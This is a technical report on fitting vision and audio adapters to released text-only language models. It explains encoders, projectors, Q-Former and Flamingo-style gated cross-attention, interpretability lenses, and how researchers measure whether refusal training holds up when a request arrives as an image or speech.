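# Adding vision and audio to released language models with small adapters

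## Language models, encoders and the idea of joining them

A vision or audio adapter is a small neural network that lets a language model built for text take images or sound as input. It connects the language model to an encoder, which turns an image or a recording into a series of vectors (ordered lists of numbers). Both of these networks are larger than the adapter and usually exist already. The adapter converts the encoder's vectors into vectors that the language model can process, and in the simplest designs it is the only part that developers train. The method takes little compute, but it raises a safety question. Developers use text to teach chat models to refuse harmful requests, and it is unclear whether the models still refuse when part of a request is an image or speech.

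### From text to vectors

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. A language model stores a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and it replaces each token of the input with its embedding. In GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, an embedding has 6,144 numbers, according to *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, Baseten's description of an adapter for the model.

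The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. Each layer does two things. The first is attention, which mixes information between positions. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, writes the attention output at position *i* as

Attn(eᵢ) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_V eⱼ

where eⱼ is the vector at position *j*, W_V is a learned matrix and the weight αᵢⱼ sets how much position *j* contributes. The layer computes these weights by multiplying the vectors by two further learned matrices and comparing the results, so a pronoun can draw heavily on the noun it stands for. In a model that generates text, *j* runs only over position *i* and those before it. The second step is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a probability for every token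 in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the input and starts again.

This procedure involves words only in the table at the bottom and the probabilities at the top. The layers between them multiply vectors by matrices, and a matrix that multiplies one list of 6,144 numbers can multiply any other list of that length. One can therefore skip the table and put a vector from another source into the sequence, and the computation runs as before. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues relied on this to place image vectors among word embeddings in any order. They had a precedent in prefix tuning, where researchers steer a language model by training a few vectors that correspond to no word and placing them before the text.

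A language model can process any vector of the right length, even one made of random numbers, but random vectors would make its output worse. Training an adapter means finding vectors that the model's layers can use, even though text alone shaped those layers. These vectors don't have to match any row of the model's embedding table.

### Image encoders

Most current image encoders are also transformers. In the standard design, which Vo describes, the encoder cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and flattens each patch into a list of pixel values. It projects each list to a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and runs the vectors through attention layers, where each patch can use information from every other. With 16-pixel patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 vectors. What those vectors represent depends on the training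 task.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned by matching images with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on batches of 32,768 pairs, pulling the two vectors of each true pair together and pushing the vectors of all false pairings apart. They had first tried predicting captions word by word, but the model learned far more slowly that way. Matching rewards only the visual detail that helps to tell one caption from another. A caption that says "dogs in a park" does little to train the encoder to record how many dogs there are or which one is on the left.

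SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, keeps the matching task and changes the arithmetic. CLIP scores each pair relative to all the others in its batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each pairing as a separate yes-or-no question, with the loss

−log σ( z · (t · x·y + b) )

Here x and y are the image and text vectors, z is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, t and b are learned numbers, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. Because no term depends on the rest of the batch, training needs less memory. The same four chips could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs, compared with 2,048 using CLIP's loss. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) added captioning and the prediction of masked content to the training, and found that the new encoders also worked better inside vision-language models. *A Strong Baseline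 for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) published a ranking in October in which versions of SigLIP 2 hold the first nine places, with less than two points between first and ninth.

MoonViT, the encoder in the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, descends from SigLIP. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi-VL Technical Report*, started from SigLIP's weights and continued training on a sum of two losses, one for matching and one for writing the text that goes with the image. That text included captions, the coordinates of objects and the words visible in the picture, all of which demand finer detail than matching does. MoonViT has about 400 million weights and takes images at their own resolution, where many older encoders first shrink everything to a fixed square. (The version in the newer Kimi K3 no longer starts from SigLIP, according to AI4Industry's *MoonViT-V2*.)

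For matching, an encoder reduces an image to a single vector. Adapters usually take the patch vectors instead. Vo advises that one vector may be enough for coarse classification, but that detailed questions need the full set of patch vectors because they preserve the layout of the image.

### Audio encoders

Sound needs an extra step before the encoder. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, first converts a recording into a spectrogram, a table of the energy in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. Its encoder then produces one vector every 20 milliseconds. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper to transcribe 680,000 hours of audio cut into 30-second segments. Later versions were trained on up to five million hours, according to *DiCoW* (2025), a paper on transcribing one chosen speaker.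 A full segment produces 1,500 vectors, each containing 1,280 numbers in the largest model. Whisper pads shorter clips with silence, so a two-second question also produces 1,500 vectors unless someone trims them.

Adapter-based systems that use Whisper keep its encoder and drop the decoder, which writes the transcript. The encoder's vectors still reflect its training on transcription, which requires information about the words but much less about who spoke or in what mood.

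Microsoft's speech encoder WavLM was trained without transcripts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, hid stretches of speech and trained the network to predict labels that a clustering program had assigned to the hidden parts. They mixed noise or a second voice into some of the clips but still required the main speaker's labels, so the network had to learn to tell voices apart. They used 94,000 hours of training data, and the network outputs one vector per 20 milliseconds. They also cite earlier work on speech encoders in which the upper layers worked best for recognising words and the lower ones for recognising speakers, so anyone who builds an adapter on such an encoder has to decide which layer to take the vectors from.

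### Freezing, full fine-tuning and LoRA

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error. Freezing a network means keeping its weights fixed during training. A frozen language model can still be used to train an adapter. The model computes an answer, the error signal passes backwards through its layers to the adapter, and only the adapter's weights change.

Full fine-tuning is the opposite choice, in which every weight may move. LoRA lies between the two. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix W₀ as it is and add the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

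h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B is *d* by *r* and A is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is small. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, as in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 4 trains 98,304. For all of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first training step. After that, the term BAx affects every input to the layer, including plain text. LoRA keeps the stored weights W₀ frozen but changes the model's behaviour, so a LoRA-tuned model counts as tuned in this report, although people sometimes describe the language model as frozen. Subtracting BA restores the original model.

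### How models learn to refuse, and how researchers measure it

After its first training, a language model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers then train it to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on sample conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt, and the training makes the better one more likely. If the prompt is a request to build a bomb, the better answer is the refusal. Reinforcement learning can also encourage refusals by rewarding acceptable answers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) find in *Frontier Vision-Language Models* that developers of vision-language models have adopted these methods from text models, but that the methods are harder to apply there because part of the evidence is no longer language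 and a model may misread it.

Every request to a text-only model in these stages was a sequence of tokens, so the model's refusal habit consists of weights that respond to patterns in vectors that began as rows of the embedding table. A company that serves a model over the internet can add separate filters, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't get those filters.

The main measure of failure is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw an answer judged harmful. Researchers also call it the attack success rate, the unsafe rate or the jailbreak success rate. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines. The two need not add up to 100%. If a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts, gives harmful answers to 25 and gives useless or irrelevant answers to the other 15, its harmful-response rate is 25%, even though it failed to refuse 40 times.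 This matters for adapters because a model that cannot make out a picture will often miss the harmful request in it and so look safe. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score, so researchers test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using innocent prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

The crudest way to identify harmful answers is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count the answers without them, but this misses an answer that apologises and then complies. Most researchers now use a classifier, often another language model with written criteria, which is quick and copes better with varied wording but still makes errors. It may mark an answer harmful because the topic is alarming, even if the instructions would never work. If its input includes only the text, it can't identify the substances in "mix these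 two" when they appear in a photograph. Classifiers also differ in strictness, so a rate of 30% in one paper and 20% in another may reflect the same behaviour. Comparisons within a study that uses the same prompts and the same classifier throughout are more reliable, but they still need enough prompts, because 10 harmful answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

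### Why people add senses after release

Some of the strongest open-weight models accept only text. In *GLM 5.2 With Vision*, Baseten explains that it built an adapter because GLM-5.2 doesn't accept images, while the flagship models from Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax do. The alternative to an adapter is to train the whole model on images and text together, which few can afford. In *Kimi K2.5*, Kimi Team (2026) started with a text model of about a trillion weights, already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. They trained an encoder separately on a trillion tokens, then trained theYhole model, including the encoder, on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images.

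Mixing images into training from the beginning may produce a better model. With the total amount of data fixed, Kimi Team's model scored 65.7 on reading text in images when they did this, and 61.5 when they held the images back until 80% of the way through training. Every version in that comparison trained the language model's own weights, so it does not measure what a frozen model with an adapter can do. Someone who downloads a finished text model can no longer add images from the beginning.

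The adapter approach goes back at least to Frozen, a 2021 system by Tsimpoukelli and colleagues that trained an image encoder to feed an unchanged language model of 7 billion weights. In 2023, LLaVA joined an existing CLIP encoder to a chat model through a projector, the simplest kind of adapter. It also popularised visual instruction tuning, or training on images paired with questions or instructions and their answers. By 2026 developers were fitting projectors to models about 100 times the size of Frozen's. Baseten's projector has 49.5 million weights and was built for GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion. *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)* describes a second adapter for the same model, with an encoder from Google's Gemma 4. Li and colleagues report that the leading laboratories have moved on to models that learn from images and text together in a single network.

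### Frozen or tuned

The description of GLM-5.2-VL lists the same text and code scores as GLM-5.2 and attributes this to the language model's unchanged weights. This deduction is sound because the adapter contributes nothing when the input has no image, and the same weights applied to the same tokens give the same probabilities. The same reasoning applies to refusals, so if the language model stays frozen, any loss of safety can appear only when an image or sound is present. If the adapter's developers also tune the language model, whether fully or with LoRA, its behaviour can change with or without images or sound.

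This holds only if the software runs the same model with the same hidden instructions and numerical precision. Baseten's main version uses the 8-bit weights that Z.ai published, so it matches that release, but a more heavily compressed copy for smaller machines would need its own check. An image also counts as present if it appears anywhere in the conversation, because the attention layers still use image tokens from earlier messages.

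The effects of tuning and of images need separate comparisons. Researchers can measure the effect of tuning by giving the model the same harmful requests, as text, before and after it is tuned. To measure the effect of an image, they can give one model the same request with and without the image, using the run without it as a blind control. A study that compares only the original model on text with the tuned model on images changes both things at once, so it cannot separate the damage caused by the weights from the damage caused by the image.

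## The projector: turning image patches into input for a language model

LLaVA's projector is a single matrix that converts each of the encoder's vectors to the length of the language model's embeddings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used it in *Visual Instruction Tuning* to connect CLIP to Vicuna, an open chat model.

### One image through LLaVA

One test picture shows a man ironing clothes at the back of a yellow taxi in city traffic. The question is "What is unusual about this image?"

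The software scales the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and CLIP cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. That gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches, each with 588 colour values. CLIP outputs Z, a set of 256 vectors with 1,024 numbers each.

Z can also come from the layer before CLIP's last. On ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, LLaVA answered 90.92% correctly with vectors from that layer and 89.96% with vectors from the last layer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the last layer's vectors represent the image as a whole at the expense of local detail.

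The projector then computes

H = W · Z

For the version of Vicuna with 7 billion weights, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, W has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns. Each number in an image token is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in one patch vector. The projector applies the same W to each of the 256 patches separately, so it cannot compare patches or count objects across them. The encoder must do this beforehand or the language model afterwards, and sometimes neither does. For example, LLaVA answered yes when asked whether a fridge held strawberry-flavoured yogurt, although the strawberries and yogurt were separate items. Liu and colleagues compare this to treating the image as a "bag of patches".

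The software then assembles the input in this order: a general instruction, a marker that opens the user's turn, the image tokens, the question, and a marker that opens the answer. During training, Liu and colleagues put the image before or after the question at random. The question takes up only about seven tokens, compared with 256 for the image. When the language model predicts the first word of the answer, its attention layers can draw on all the image tokens.

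LLaVA's answer described a man ironing clothes on the back of a minivan and explained that people normally do this at home. When asked what was happening in the scene, it said he was on top of a yellow SUV, holding a portable ladder. It recognized the ironing and why it was unusual, but mistook the taxi for a minivan or SUV and the ironing board for a ladder.

The system gave these answers after two stages of training. The first trained only W, and the second trained W and the language model together. Liu and colleagues liken the first stage to training a visual tokenizer for a frozen language model, though the comparison is loose because W's output is not limited to a fixed vocabulary. The second stage may not be essential for conversation. According to *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes, training only the projection was enough for LLaVA's chat demonstration, though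 it took longer.

### Two layers instead of one

LLaVA-1.5, released later in 2023, has a projector with two matrices:

H = W₂ · GELU(W₁Z + b₁) + b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) names GELU as the function between the matrices. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. Without it, W₂ and W₁ would multiply out to a single matrix, and the second layer would add nothing. GELU lets the projector respond to combinations of features, for example by raising an output only when a patch is both round and white.

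The second layer improved LLaVA modestly. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) changed the model step by step and scored each version on MME, a test of yes-or-no questions about pictures. Adding one large set of questions and answers raised the score from 809.6 to 1197.0, a prompt that asked for short answers raised it to 1323.8, and the projector's second layer then raised it to 1355.2. Training data evidently mattered more than the shape of the projector. But the language model was also trained in these runs, which can compensate for a crude projector, so the second layer may help more when the language model is frozen.

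LLaVA-1.5 also takes larger images, at 336 by 336 pixels. Each image is divided into 24 rows of 24 patches, so the language model receives 576 image tokens. The larger images don't require a larger projector, because it applies the same matrices to every patch. Its size depends on the lengths of its input and output vectors. *X-LLaVA* (2024), which adapts the larger LLaVA-1.5 model to Korean, gives the original model's lengths as 1,024 and 5,120.

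| System | Vector entering | Middle layer | Image token | Projector weights | Share of language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion | 1,024 | none | 4,096 | 4.2 million | 0.06% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 21 million | 0.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 1,024 | 5,120 | 5,120 | 31 million | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with MoonViT | 4,608 (inferred) | 4,608 (inferred) | 6,144 | 49.5 million | 0.007% |

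The last row is Baseten's adapter, described in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained it to connect MoonViT, from Kimi K2.6, to GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion weights by their count. They merge each two-by-two block of patches into one image token covering 28 by 28 pixels, so a 448-pixel square image becomes 256 image tokens instead of 1,024.

The layer sizes in that row are inferred. MoonViT descends from SigLIP, whose vectors have 1,152 numbers each, and four of them joined end to end make 4,608. One matrix from 4,608 to 4,608 and another from 4,608 to 6,144 contain 49.5 million weights in total, which matches the published count.

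GLM-5.2 is about a hundred times the size of the smaller LLaVA-1.5, but its projector is less than two and a half times the size of that model's projector. Language models grow mostly by adding layers and by making the networks inside those layers wider or more numerous, which doesn't change what the projector has to produce. With the projector, the frozen GLM-5.2 scored 14.5 points higher on a difficult exam when it was given the pictures than when it wasn't.

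### Why a small map can be enough

Suppose that CLIP marks a striped patch by adding a certain vector u to its output. Suppose also that the language model's layers react to some vector d much as they react to text about stripes. A matrix that contains the product d·uᵀ converts one into the other. W can hold a whole sum of such products,

W = d₁u₁ᵀ + d₂u₂ᵀ + d₃u₃ᵀ + …

and if the u vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, up to 1,024 of these conversions can run side by side without interfering. The matrix only has to store the pairings. CLIP's training has already produced a way to detect stripes, and the language model's training has covered what people write about them.

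This explanation assumes that the encoder's vectors already contain the distinctions the language model needs, because a matrix can rotate, stretch and mix those vectors but cannot add a distinction they lack. If an encoder gave a squirrel and a rabbit the same vector, no projector could make the language model tell them apart.

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tested how well a single linear layer can connect an image encoder to a language model. They froze the encoder and the language model, GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and trained only the layer between them to produce captions. They did this with three encoders whose training had involved different amounts of language. BEIT was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, without any text. NF-ResNet-50 was trained to sort images into named classes. The third encoder, a version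 of CLIP, was trained on full captions.

They scored the captions with CIDEr-D, which rewards informative words that also occur in human captions. On COCO photographs, the linear layer scored 54.9 with CLIP, 36.2 with NF-ResNet-50, 22.3 with BEIT, and about 5 with encoders that had random weights. Its score with CLIP was higher than the 47.5 of a heavier method that used the same CLIP encoder and GPT-J but tuned the encoder and trained extra modules inside the language model.

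Questions about images were harder. After four worked examples, GPT-J answered 37.0% correctly with no image, 40.3% with CLIP's image tokens and 31.7% with BEIT's. Without examples, it scored 20.6% with no image and 25.3% with a random encoder, so inserting meaningless vectors can change a result by several points. BEIT's 24.9% in that setting is therefore not evidence that GPT-J used what was in the image.

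BEIT's vectors conveyed an animal's general traits to GPT-J, but usually not enough to identify the animal. Merullo and colleagues generated captions for photographs of 50 kinds of animal and counted how often the caption named the right one. The shares were 59% for CLIP, 43% for NF-ResNet-50, 13% for BEIT and 0.4% for a random encoder. When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it was usually a similar one. On average, it shared 62% of the listed properties, such as stripes, claws or a jungle habitat, with the animal in the picture, about the same as for CLIP's mistakes (59%).

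The three encoders also differ in architecture and in how many image tokens they supply (from 2 to 196), so the ranking alone does not prove that language made the difference. Merullo and colleagues found stronger evidence when they fitted a new linear layer to a BEIT that had received additional training on named classes. On NoCaps, a caption test with many unusual objects, BEIT's score rose from 18.9 to 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9. Training on category labels had given the encoder's vectors the distinctions that GPT-J needed.

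Even one vector for a whole image can be useful. In *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*, Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023) fed a frozen language model of 6.7 billion weights a single linearly projected CLIP vector per picture. They trained the system, which also retrieves images, on one GPU in a day. Given five captions of a picture story, it found the right final picture 13.2% of the time. Adding the four earlier pictures raised this to 18.2%, so the frozen model was combining image vectors with text across a long input.

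The evidence is too weak to conclude that all large networks arrive at the same arrangement of concepts, up to a change of coordinates. Lee and colleagues looked for the best linear map, plus a constant, from the word embeddings of a Kimi model to those of several Qwen3 models. On held-out words, the error was 77% to 89% of the total squared length of the target embeddings, so even two language models' embeddings of the same words did not line up well. A projector has an easier task, because its output does not have to match any particular embedding.

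### Where an image becomes a concept

An image patch that shows part of a dog enters the language model as 6,144 numbers, and dozens of layers later the model outputs "dog". Researchers disagree about where the concept arises. Some think the projector's output represents something close to raw appearance, which the language model's layers then identify as a dog. Others think the output already represents the concept, and the layers only have to turn it into a word.

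Much of the evidence about the language model's layers comes from the logit lens. A language model normally scores every possible next word by multiplying its final vector by an output matrix, which has one row for each word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to the vector at some position after an earlier layer, such as layer 5 or 20, and lists the top-scoring words.

*Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied this method to image tokens in LLaVA and found that tokens from a plate yield nothing meaningful in the early layers, but yield "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) also found object words at the matching positions in LLaVA-1.5's later layers. It reported that blanking out the tokens on and next to an object, about 33 on average, reduced the model's ability to name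 the object more than blanking out 40 random tokens did. The information therefore stays near the object's place in the image. In Qwen2-VL-2B, however, only 6.5% of image tokens gave the correct object word even in the best layer.

In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) conclude that the language model itself translates images into text. They used cosine similarity to compare image tokens at the input of a LLaVA-style model with the model's word embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The nearest words were fragments of computer code, with a similarity of about 0.1. At the output, the same positions gave "tail" and "belly" for parts of a cat.

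Kim and colleagues also trained models in which image tokens could not gather information through the language model's attention, although text tokens could still attend to them. With a language model of 3 billion weights, the average score on tests of reading text and charts fell from 27.4 to 10.7. With 7 billion weights, it fell only from 31.8 to 27.6. The language model's layers therefore do process images, but the larger model kept most of its ability when image tokens could not use attention. Both versions used a tuned language model, so the size of the effect in a frozen one is unknown.

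The logit lens assumes that every layer represents "dog" with the same direction as the output matrix does. If an early layer uses a different direction, which later layers rotate into place, the lens will miss the concept in that early layer.

Researchers at Anthropic designed the Jacobian lens to correct for this, and describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a tiny change to a vector at layer ℓ would alter the model's final vectors, average this effect over a thousand text prompts, and only then apply the output matrix. Lee and colleagues adapted the tool to image tokens. For each word *w* they computed the direction

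v(w, ℓ) = average of ∂(u_w · h_final) / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, h_final is the vector after the last layer and u_w is the word's row in the output matrix. Moving h_ℓ along v(w, ℓ) raises the word's final score fastest, on average over 23 images. The score of "dog" for a patch is the product of its vector with the direction for "dog".

The two tools give different results on photographs of dogs on grass. In GLM-5.2's early layers, the logit lens gives "grass" for nearly the whole image, and "dog" starts to replace it on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. The Jacobian lens gives "dog" for those patches from layer 12. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with six dog pictures and six cat pictures, using hand-drawn outlines of the animals. The Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50 of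 78. Up to about layer 45, the logit lens scored "dog" above "cat" even on the bodies of cats, so its results partly reflected a general bias towards one word.

Lee and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes one weighted sum of a vector's numbers, to tell object patches from background. On the projector's output, the probe reached an AUC of 0.96, meaning that it scores a random object patch above a random background patch 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No later layer improved on this by more than 0.03. They take these results to mean that the concepts come from the encoder and projector, and that GLM-5.2's layers translate them into its vocabulary.

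The probe is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Its score of 0.96 leaves only 0.04 for the later layers to add, and telling an object from its background is easier than knowing what the object is. The Jacobian lens gives better evidence because it separates dogs from cats, but its directions include the average effect of all the later layers. It therefore shows that the difference between a dog and a cat is present early and that the later layers turn it into the right word. Whether the early form counts as a concept depends partly on the definition.

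Lee and colleagues strengthened the case with an intervention. They added the "cat" direction, scaled to a fifth of the image tokens' usual length, to the tokens for an image of a dog. "Cat" overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials, and the model's written answers changed to match. The model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases. Adding random directions, the output matrix's row for "cat" or the average difference between cat and dog images instead changed the result in at most one trial in 24. Adding the "cat" direction to the words of the question changed none.

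In smaller Qwen3 models with projectors (4, 8 and 14 billion weights), the Jacobian lens found only a weak signal and the same intervention changed at most one answer in 12, although these models also named the animals correctly. Lee and colleagues do not attribute the difference in results to scale, because the Qwen3 models also differ from GLM-5.2 in family and in part of the projector's training.

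A third method may reconcile the findings. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image tokens with a language model's internal vectors for words in a sentence. They ran about 3 million image captions through each language model, stored the vectors from several layers, and looked up the five closest matches for each image token. Across 15 vision-language models and all layers, a judging model found at least one fitting description for 68% of image tokens, against 24% with the logit lens and 32% with plain word embeddings. The same lenient standard applied to all three methods, and it also accepted descriptions of something elsewhere in the image.

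Image tokens at the model's input resemble text vectors from the middle of the model, often layer 8 or 16. A word's embedding contains little information about which sense is meant, and the early layers add that from the surrounding text. The projector's output seems to skip this stage and enter in a form close to words already processed in context. That would explain why it does not resemble the vectors in the embedding table and why the logit lens reveals so little in it at early layers. Krojer and colleagues saw the pattern in nine combinations of encoder and language model after training only the projector, and replacing its three layers with a linear map made no substantial difference. They did not test whether the descriptions they found affect a model's answers.

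In the frozen GLM-5.2, the encoder and projector seem to supply most of the content, which the language model's layers then put into words. The weak signals in Qwen3 and the losses that Kim and colleagues measured are good reasons not to assume this is true of every model.

### How image and text vectors converge

Lee and colleagues also measured how similar image and text tokens are at each layer of GLM-5.2. They computed the cosine similarity between the average vector of all image tokens and the average vector of all text tokens. It was 0.02 at the input, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77, the last. At the input, the similarity between individual image tokens and their nearest word embedding averaged 0.059, barely above the 0.057 for random vectors of the same length.

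The distance between the two groups is called the modality gap, and it is one possible explanation for why a model might miss a harmful request in a picture. The gap may remain at the last layer despite a similarity of 0.91, because groups with similar averages can still differ in other ways. When Lee and colleagues plotted the individual vectors along their main directions of variation, the last layer's image and text tokens partly overlapped but remained largely separable.

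## Other ways to connect an encoder to a language model

A projector turns every patch vector into an image token, so one picture adds hundreds of positions to the input, and every layer of the language model has to process them. Some developers compress the image before it enters the model. Others feed the image into the deeper layers instead of adding it to the input, and a few don't use an encoder. These choices determine how many weights need training and whether the model still behaves as before when there is no image.

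### A trained encoder in front of a frozen model

Frozen, the 2021 system of Tsimpoukelli and colleagues, trains its image encoder, an NF-ResNet-50, from random weights, using only gradients passed back through the language model. The encoder reduces a picture to a single vector. A matrix expands this vector to twice the length of an embedding, and the result is split into two image tokens, which are placed before the text. Unlike the trained vectors in prefix tuning, which are the same for every input, these tokens depend on the picture. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tried one, two and four tokens, and two worked best.

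They trained the encoder on about three million captioned images, usually for a single pass. They then tested the system on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, although they had trained it only to write captions. As a control, they trained another version on blacked-out images.

| Share of VQAv2 questions answered correctly | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen | 29.5% | 38.2% |
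| Language model tuned on the captions | 24.0% | 29.2% |
| Blind control | 26.2% | 33.3% |

The image added only three to five points, because the language model could guess many answers from the question alone. Tuning the language model made the results worse than those without an image. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of caption data compared with the text the model was originally trained on.

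The system could still use the frozen language model's knowledge. Given a picture of an aeroplane and the question "who invented this?", it could name the Wright brothers, even though the caption data used general words such as "person" instead of names. On OK-VQA, where the questions require outside knowledge, it scored 12.6% after four examples, compared with 6.6% for a version with a 400-million-weight language model.

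Frozen's weakness is its vision. It represents each image with only two tokens, which leaves little room for detail. Its encoder is also trained from scratch on only three million captioned images, while CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Oscar, which was trained on VQAv2, scored 73.8% on that benchmark.

### Compressing the image with learned queries

The Q-Former keeps a ready-made encoder and summarises its output using cross-attention, a variant of attention in which one series of vectors draws information from another. The first series supplies the queries, and the second supplies the keys, which the layer compares with the queries, and the values, which it mixes in.

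The Q-Former in *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) has 32 queries, which are trained weights and start out the same for every image. The queries attend to one another in every layer and to the encoder's vectors in every second layer. The output is 32 vectors of 768 numbers, whatever the size of the image. That is less than a tenth as many numbers as a large CLIP encoder supplies in its 257 vectors of 1,024. A single matrix then converts the 32 vectors to the length of the language model's embeddings, and they go before the text.

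The Q-Former has 188 million weights and trains in two stages, with the encoder frozen in both. The first stage doesn't involve the language model. The Q-Former learns to match images with captions, to judge whether a pair belongs together, and to write captions with its own text module. That module has no direct access to the image, so all the image information it uses must pass through the 32 queries. In the second stage, Li and colleagues attach the frozen language model and train the Q-Former on the errors in the model's text. Training the largest version took less than nine days on one machine with 16 GPUs.

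Without the first stage, scores on VQAv2 were far lower, and with OPT, one of the language models Li and colleagues tried, scores got drastically worse as training went on. They call this catastrophic forgetting, but OPT was frozen, so the deterioration must have been in the adapter.

BLIP-2 scored 65.0% on VQAv2 without training on its questions, while Flamingo, a DeepMind system with 54 times as many trained weights, scored 56.3%. The gap is weak evidence about the adapters because the language models also differ. BLIP-2 got this score with a version of FlanT5, which had already been trained to follow instructions. With the larger OPT model, which had not, it scored 52.6%, close to the 51.8% of a Flamingo of similar size. On OK-VQA, the full-sized Flamingo beat BLIP-2 by 50.6% to 45.9%, and Li and colleagues suspect that this is because Flamingo's 70-billion-weight language model contains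 more knowledge.

BLIP-2 did not improve when the prompt included worked examples. Li and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which each sample had just one image and its text. Frozen was also trained on single pairs, and it did improve with examples. But a blind control, which could not see the images, improved almost as much, so the text of the examples may explain most of Frozen's gain. Results from Flamingo support Li and colleagues' explanation. When its developers removed web pages that mix several images with text from the training data, a small version's overall score in tests with four examples fell from 70.7 to 53.4.

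Another limitation of the basic design is that the Q-Former selects its 32 vectors without using the question, so they may leave out details needed to answer it, such as small print. For a version specialised in answering questions, Li and colleagues also fed the question into the Q-Former to guide the selection.

### Cross-attention layers with a gate

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) inserts new blocks between the layers of a frozen language model to bring in image information. A module that, like the Q-Former, uses learned queries first compresses each image to 64 vectors. In each new block, the queries come from the vectors at the text positions, and the keys and values come from the 64 image vectors. The only addition to the language model's input is a marker where each image belongs.

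A block has two parts, cross-attention and a feed-forward network, and Vo describes a separate gate for each. If y is the vector at a text position and x stands for the image vectors, the block computes

y′ = y + tanh(α₁) · CrossAttention(y, x)

y″ = y′ + tanh(α₂) · FeedForward(y′)

The gates α₁ and α₂ are single trained numbers, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Both gates start at 0, and tanh(0) = 0, so each block initially returns y″ = y and the system gives exactly the same output as the original language model. Without the gates, randomly initialised blocks would disturb the vectors throughout the model from the first training step.

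A gate that starts at zero can still learn because the slope of tanh at 0 is 1. A small change in α₁ therefore changes y′ in proportion to the cross-attention output, and the error signal reaches the gate. The error signal to the weights inside the block is multiplied by tanh(α₁), which is zero at first, so those weights start to change only after the gate has moved slightly away from zero. In a Flamingo model with 24 gated blocks, the gates moved away from zero quickly at all depths.

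Alayrac and colleagues tested these choices on their smallest model, which has about 3 billion weights. The overall score is the average of the model's results on five tests, each divided by the best earlier result on that test.

| Version | Overall score | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Full design, a block at every layer | 70.7 | 1.74 |
| No gates | 66.5 | 1.74 |
| A block at every fourth layer | 68.8 | 1.02 |
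| One block in the middle | 59.8 | 0.87 |
| Language model tuned as well | 62.7 | 2.42 |

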